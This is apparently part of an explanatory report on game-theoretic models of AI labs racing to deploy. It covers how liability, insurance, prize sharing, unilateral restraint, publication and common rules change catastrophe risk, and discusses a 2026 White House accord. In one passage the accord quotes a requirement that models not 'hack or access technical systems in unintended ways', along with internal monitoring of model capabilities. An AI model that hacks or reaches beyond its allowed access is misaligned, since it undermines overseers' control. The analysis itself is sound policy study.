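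In Gan's model, labs also race harder as their number grows, but for a different reason: each new lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed total. In the main scenario, the racing hurdle is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. With more labs, each one takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

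Those figures assume that splitting the industry does not change the danger at a given speed. If every new lab adds another dangerous system, the hurdle stops rising after the third lab, and each lab may slow down a little. The total chance of catastrophe still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, because more systems could fail. Armstrong and colleagues found a case in which extra teams made a race safer, but it depended on differences in skill, and Gan's labs are equally capable.

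### What the contestants leave out

Even contestants who took full account of one another's losses might accept more danger than the public would want. Tan compares his rivals with a planner who adds up the payoffs of both. The planner counts the shared loss twice and would deploy only if

V > (c + 2rL) / (1 − r)

In the example with a shared loss of 150, the prize would have to be above 180 if both rivals' losses are counted, compared with 105 for a leader who counts only its own. If a disaster also cost people outside the race 600, a planner who included them would require a prize above 480. How much of the harm to outsiders L leaves out depends on who the rivals are. If they are governments that treat their citizens' losses as their own, L leaves out only the losses of people in other countries. If they are companies, it leaves out the losses of almost everyone.

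Gan's common rule has the same limitation. It maximises the combined value of the three labs, so the 6% chance of catastrophe that remains is the level that is best for them. Suppose a catastrophe would also harm everybody else by nine times the labs' combined value. A rule that counted this harm would accept another month of delay to cut the danger by 0.025%, rather than requiring a cut of 0.25%, and would leave a smaller risk.

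Delay also harms the public, however, because people wait longer for any benefits of the technology. The common rule is too lenient because people could lose what they already have, including their lives, as well as those future benefits. If outsiders could lose only the future benefits of AI, as the labs lose only their future value, counting outsiders' losses would not change the rule, because the losses from delay and from a catastrophe would grow in the same proportion.

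The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profits, and the two researchers note that firms would find it easier to keep to a safe pace if they also counted some of society's losses. The head of a company might care about more than profits because she fears for her own family. That fear would help her slow down in their model, but in Tan's game it would make no difference as long as she was certain that an equally dangerous rival would deploy if she did not.

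## Liability, prize sharing and common rules

A contestant that takes more care gives up some of its chance of winning, while its rivals and the public get most of the benefit. Courts, governments and the contestants themselves can change these incentives. Liability makes an accident more expensive for the contestant that causes it, prize sharing reduces the loss from coming second, and a common rule slows every contestant at once.

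### Making the winner pay for an accident

In the two-firm model of precaution, a firm that accepts a higher accident risk has a better chance of winning, and neither firm considers the harm to outsiders, B. Suppose a court orders the firm that causes an accident to pay a share k of that harm. If both firms accept a risk r, a little more risk still improves a firm's chance of winning at the rate 1/(4r). But winning is now worth less, because after an accident the winner pays kB and the loser does not. Extra risk also puts kB in danger, along with the prize, in the half of cases in which the firm would have won anyway. In equilibrium

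[(1 − r)(V + h) − rkB] / (4r) = (V + L + kB) / 2

which gives

r = (V + h) / (3V + h + 2L + 3kB)

Liability has a weight of 3 in this formula, and the shared loss L has a weight of only 2. The loser also bears the shared loss, so it doesn't make winning less attractive.

In one example, the prize is 90, the loser harm is 30, there is no shared loss, and an accident does 900 of harm to outsiders. Without liability, each firm accepts a risk of 40%. The risk falls to 21% if the firm must pay a tenth of the harm to outsiders and to 4% if it must pay all of it. Full liability therefore cuts outsiders' average loss, before any compensation, from 360 to 36.

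Both firms would still gain from a common rule. Each expects 10.8 at a risk of 4%, and would expect 20.4 if both cut the risk to 2%.

The formula also assumes that the firm can pay. Steven Shavell described what happens when it can't in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment proof when a court can order it to pay more than it owns. A firm with assets of 90 can lose only 90, so it treats a harm of 900 as if it were a harm of 90, and the risk stays at 21%. The risk would be the same if the harm were 9,000, and outsiders would then lose 1,895 on average and recover 19. Shavell pointed out that such a party also takes up dangerous activities too readily and has little reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay.

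Liability can even favour the firm with fewer assets. Suppose one firm has assets of 90 and the other can pay the full 900. Solving the firms' conditions together gives a risk of about 14% for the poorer firm and 5% for the richer one. The poorer firm therefore wins almost three races in four.

### Paying before anything goes wrong

A firm that could not pay for a disaster may still be able to afford insurance against one. Suppose the law requires the winner to insure outsiders in full before it starts its project, and the insurer can measure how careful the firm has been. For a harm of 900 and a risk of 4%, a fair premium is 36, which a firm with assets of 90 can afford. Each extra percentage point of risk adds 9 to the premium, so the firm faces the same calculation as under unlimited liability and chooses a risk of 4%.

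If the insurer cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, it has to charge both the same premium, so a firm pays nothing extra for taking more risk. The premium still makes winning less valuable, so firms race less hard. The equilibrium risk is (V + h) / (3V + h + B), or 10%. The fair premium is 90, everything the firm owns. The winner expects to lose 9 after paying it, but still prefers that to losing the race, which costs 27 on average.

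| Arrangement | Accident risk | Outsiders' average loss after compensation | Each firm expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 40% | 360 | 18 |
| Liability, assets of 90 | 21% | 171 | 14.2 |
| Insurance, same premium for both | 10% | 0 | −18 |
| Insurance, premium matched to the firm's risk | 4% | 0 | 10.8 |

Insurance works best when somebody can measure the risk. Risk is hardest to measure for accidents that have never happened, and an insurer that underestimates it may be unable to pay claims.

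Tan proposes that a firm post capital before it deploys artificial general intelligence, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The trigger has to come before the disaster, because after a global catastrophe nobody would be left to collect. In the earlier example from his model, deployment costs 20, the risk is one third and the shared loss is 150. Either rival would rather deploy than follow once the prize exceeds 30, although the two together break even only at 180. Posted capital K raises the first figure to

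(c + rK) / (1 − r)

To bring it up to 180, K must be 300, twice the shared loss. Tan calls this the double liability rule because it makes the leader face the losses of both rivals.

His formula does not quite match his description of the scheme. In the formula, the leader loses its capital only if the system fails, which happens one time in three, but in the description it forfeits the capital for any uncertified deployment, even if nothing goes wrong. Losing 100 for certain would deter the leader as much as a one-in-three chance of losing 300, so the scheme he describes needs only a third as much capital.

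The rule also fails to stop rivals from deploying at an expected loss, contrary to Tan's claim. With a prize of 200 and capital of 300 at stake, both still hurry, although the leader expects to lose 36.7 and the follower 50. The posted capital raises the prize at which they begin to race from 30 to 180, but it also raises the leader's break-even prize from 105 to 255. The total payoff does improve, because whoever collects the forfeited capital gains 100 on average. Paying the forfeited capital to the other rival would work better, because capital of 150 would then be enough to keep each rival from deploying unless it expected to gain.

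Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the scheme suits severe accidents that people survive, and that smaller sums would still discourage unsafe deployment. But a leader who expects to dominate its rival completely might be willing to forfeit the money.

### Sharing the prize

If losing is less painful, a firm has less reason to take risks to avoid it. Suppose the loser in the two-firm model receives a share q of the prize whenever the project succeeds, and there is no other harm. Winning instead of losing is now worth (1 − 2q)V, and a careless winner endangers only its own share, (1 − q)V. The equilibrium risk is

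r = (1 − 2q) / (3 − 4q)

The danger a firm accepts is one third when the winner takes the whole prize, one quarter when the loser gets a quarter of it, and zero when they split it equally. With an equal split, a firm gains nothing by being first, so it has no reason to accept any danger.

An equal split of the prize does not remove the risk if the rival's victory also harms the loser. With a prize of 90 and a harm to the loser of 30, the risk is still 25%, because the winner ends up with 45 and the loser with 15. The risk disappears only when the loser gets two thirds of the prize, which leaves both with 30.

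Sharing also weakens the incentive to do the work. In the earlier research race, two firms each spend 20 on a discovery worth 90, and sometimes neither succeeds. An equal split cuts their total spending from 40 to 10. If the discovery harms nobody, the best total is 22.4, so equal sharing replaces too much research with too little. Giving the loser about 26% of the prize would bring the total to 22.4. If the discovery does 45 of harm to outsiders, the best total is 10, which is what an equal split produces.

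In Tan's model, the follower's share must reach

q = rL / (c + 2rL)

before the rivals stop deploying at an expected loss. With a shared loss of 150 this is 42%, and with a loss of 600 it is 48%. Unlike his liability rule, it does close the gap. At a prize of 180 and a share of 42%, leader and follower both expect exactly zero. The right share depends on a danger that nobody can measure well, and Tan suggests erring on the generous side, because a delayed benefit can still arrive later and a global catastrophe is final. But at an equal split each would rather let the other pay the deployment cost, so even a safe system might wait.

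Tan points to the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, as a way to share the gains. In the original proposal, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits for the public good. Paying the public changes the firms' incentives much less than paying the loser would. If the public took half the prize in the two-firm model, the risk without other harms would still be one third. With a loser harm of 30, it would rise from 40% to 45%, because a smaller prize also gives a careless winner less to lose. Giving half away would make the firms safer only if an accident harmed them in some way besides losing the prize.

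Rivals can also share a prize by owning parts of one another. If the owners of two firms swap a quarter of their shares, each firm's owners receive a quarter of whatever the other wins, and the risk falls to one quarter, as it does when the loser gets that share directly. *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions* (Konrad, 2006) studies shareholdings that give a firm part of a rival's profit but no control of the rival. Konrad found that a strong firm with a large share in its closest competitor may stop bidding, and the prize may then go to a firm that values it less.

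A shareholding in a rival may save little spending when other firms are also competing. In an invented example, three firms value a prize at 90, 85 and 80 in an all-pay auction. Without shareholdings, the first two compete and spend 83 in total on average. If the first firm owns a quarter of the second, there is an equilibrium in which the first bids nothing, the third takes its place, and average total spending is still 78.

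All these arrangements require the winner to hand over money after winning. A court can enforce this against a firm that has won a patent, but it may be unable to do so against the owner of a technology powerful enough to dominate its rivals. Tan recommends such payments for the second case.

### One lab that slows down

A company that worries about accidents could slow down without waiting for a law. Gan calculates the effect of this in his model of three AI labs. When the labs race, they spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

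| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance if all three adopt that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row shows the share the labs would choose together. If one lab adopts it alone, risk falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding every lab would bring. Most of that fall comes from the lab's own system. If the other two had stayed at 50%, the risk would have been about 61%, so their slower pace accounts for only about four of the 18 points.

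Gan finds that a small act of restraint near the starting point leads two rivals to slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's other business, and to speed up if it is worth less. In his main scenario the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so they do neither.

By Gan's formulas, the restrained lab would arrive after 69 months and its rivals after about 20, which would cut its chance of commercial leadership from one in three to about one in a hundred. A much milder rule would do more good if it applied to all three labs. If the labs could delay by no more than a year, their best common choice would be to spend 7.7% on research, which would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

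Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but a new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

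A pause that depends on having a lead makes sense in some models. In the restrained equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader gets a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. But two tied firms also pause in that equilibrium, provided they are not too far ahead of safety. A policy of pausing only with a clear lead therefore omits the case in which a pause by both firms does the most good.

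A pledge to pause as long as the others do could keep rivals from deploying. In the example with a shared loss of 150, each rival gets 0 if both wait and −30 if both try to deploy. If one credibly promises to wait as long as the other does, the other must choose between those two outcomes and will wait. The promise helps only if each can see what the other is doing early enough to respond. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed for the whole period, and he concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would collapse because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

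### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fudenberg and Koh recall that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called earlier that month for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of other American AI firms had supported him. The accord does not limit the speed of development.

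Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quote the accord at length. Each company promises internal controls to monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The controls must cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

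*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

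Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race in his model, because each lab can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from arriving early. He adds that turning the four promises into law, which the signatories say may make sense over time, would make them binding without changing either condition. The published wording supports his reading, since it includes no penalties, no limit on research and no requirement to publish audit results.

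One clause requires the board committee to ensure that the company fixes any problems the auditors find, so a serious problem might still delay a release. Gan's model can't represent such a delay, because its labs never discover a fault that stops them. But the accord lets each company decide when a problem is solved, and a company with a rival close behind has a reason to decide quickly.

### Safer work at the same race

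The accord could also lower the risk by making labs devote more computing power to safety. Gan calculates that if every lab raised safety's share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put all the rest into research, raising research's share from 50% to 75% and leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4%.

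Better safety research has a similar effect. If the labs learned a quarter more from each month of it, the chance of catastrophe at the old speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would speed up, spending 61% on research instead of 50%, and the risk would be 66%. Racing cancels about a quarter of the gain in this case and up to a third in others that Gan considers. The risk still falls in Gan's calculations, although Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found a case in which a safer technology led to more disasters.

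Faster safety research can also help firms restrain themselves. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that keep to the pace of safety give up 5 points of yearly growth in profits, because safety advances at half their top speed. If it advanced at three quarters of that speed, they would give up only 2.5 points, so they could sustain the safe pace at a lower level of danger. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger rises in proportion to how far the firms are ahead of safety, racing can be an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

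### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, labs would slow to the common pace even with no limit on speed. They would all work from the same knowledge, so no lab could get ahead and win the prize by hurrying.

Publication would also make each lab take into account the whole danger of its research. When one of three labs does slightly more research on a shared technology, all three reach it slightly earlier and the danger to everyone rises slightly. Both effects are a third as large as they would be if all three labs made the same increase. Each lab therefore faces the same tradeoff between earlier profits and extra danger as the three do together, and their average research share falls to the 0.06% they would choose jointly.

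Real publication falls well short of this. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and by Gan's figures even a three-month lead raises its odds against a rival by about a quarter. A lab can also keep some research private. Gan's model ignores the fact that foreign competitors can read what a lab publishes. It also ignores people who might use the published findings to do harm, because it counts only accidents in the labs' own development. Gan distinguishes publication from inspections of how much computing power a lab spends on safety, since inspections don't give rivals the lab's findings.

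### Who gains from each remedy

A remedy that helps the contestants may not help anyone else. Suppose three companies compete in a lottery contest for the licence to build a polluting plant. The licence is worth 90, and the plant will do 60 worth of harm to people downstream.

| Remedy | Total effort | Each company expects | People downstream lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| No company may spend more than 5 | 15 | 25 | 60 |
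| The winner keeps half and each loser gets a quarter | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| The winner compensates the people downstream | 20 | 3.3 | 0 |

The spending limit and the shared prize save the companies most of what they would spend competing, but they do not reduce the pollution of the river. Making the winner compensate the people harmed reduces its gain from 90 to 30, so the companies spend less on competing. If the damage exceeded 90, liability would stop the project because no company would want the licence, whereas companies would still compete for it under the other two remedies.

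Accidents are different because contestants who race less also cause fewer of them. In the simplest two-firm model, splitting the prize equally removes the accident risk even though neither firm cares about outsiders. But firms that choose a common rule for their own benefit still ignore the public's losses, so a government that wanted those losses counted would have to set the rule itself or charge the firms for the danger to others.

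Compensating losers can also go too far. Courts do not normally make a company pay a competitor for customers it won with a better product. Customers often benefit from the competition that harms the losing firm, and a rule that protected every losing firm would protect bad products. Liability for an accident doesn't raise this difficulty, because people downstream of a failed reactor don't benefit from the failure.

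### Objections to a common rule

A common rule works only if someone can detect cheating. If one lab secretly speeds up while the others obey, it gains a head start. Counting chips is not enough to catch it, because labs use the same chips for research, safety work and customers. Inspections may also expose trade secrets, so a firm may resist them even if it wants its rivals to slow down.

Tan adds that good monitoring can cause a crisis near the end of a race. While both sides are years from deployment, proof that the other cannot yet deploy removes the need to hurry. But if a state learns that its rival is about to succeed, it may launch an unsafe system first to avoid certain defeat. He recommends combining verification with a shared prize, so that the side about to lose has less to fear. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know one another's capabilities can also be more reckless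 than teams that know nothing. A rule may therefore be safer if inspectors report only whether a lab has kept within the limit, not how much progress it has made.

Foreign rivals may also stay outside the rule. Suppose two of Gan's three labs follow it and the third, in another country, keeps spending 50% of its computing power on research. By his formulas, the chance of catastrophe would be about 39%, far below 75% but far above 6%, and the third lab would have about a 96% chance of leading commercially. A government that expects this may refuse to bind its own companies. The signatories of the White House accord are all American, so even if it had limited speed, it would not have bound foreign developers.

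Gan's common rule would also harm anyone whom the finished technology would have cured or made richer, because they would have to wait about four years longer for it. Customers could use the existing systems more in the meantime. When labs cut research from 50% of their computing power to almost nothing, the share left for serving customers rises from 45% to about 95%. In Gan's model, labs earn nothing from this extra use, and he does not estimate whether customers would be better off overall.

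An agreement among competitors to go slowly may also be cover for a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. A firm that owns a quarter of its rival gets back a quarter of the rival's profit on every customer it loses to that rival by charging more, so shareholdings that make a race less intense can also raise prices.

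Gan suggests allowing standards for safety and the pace of research while forbidding agreements on prices or output. American law leaves some room for this, since Department of Justice guidance applies a rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, weighing an agreement's benefits against its damage to competition. Gan does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. A limit on research is hard to separate from a limit on output when better models are what the companies sell, and the regular meetings that the accord promises could raise the same concern.
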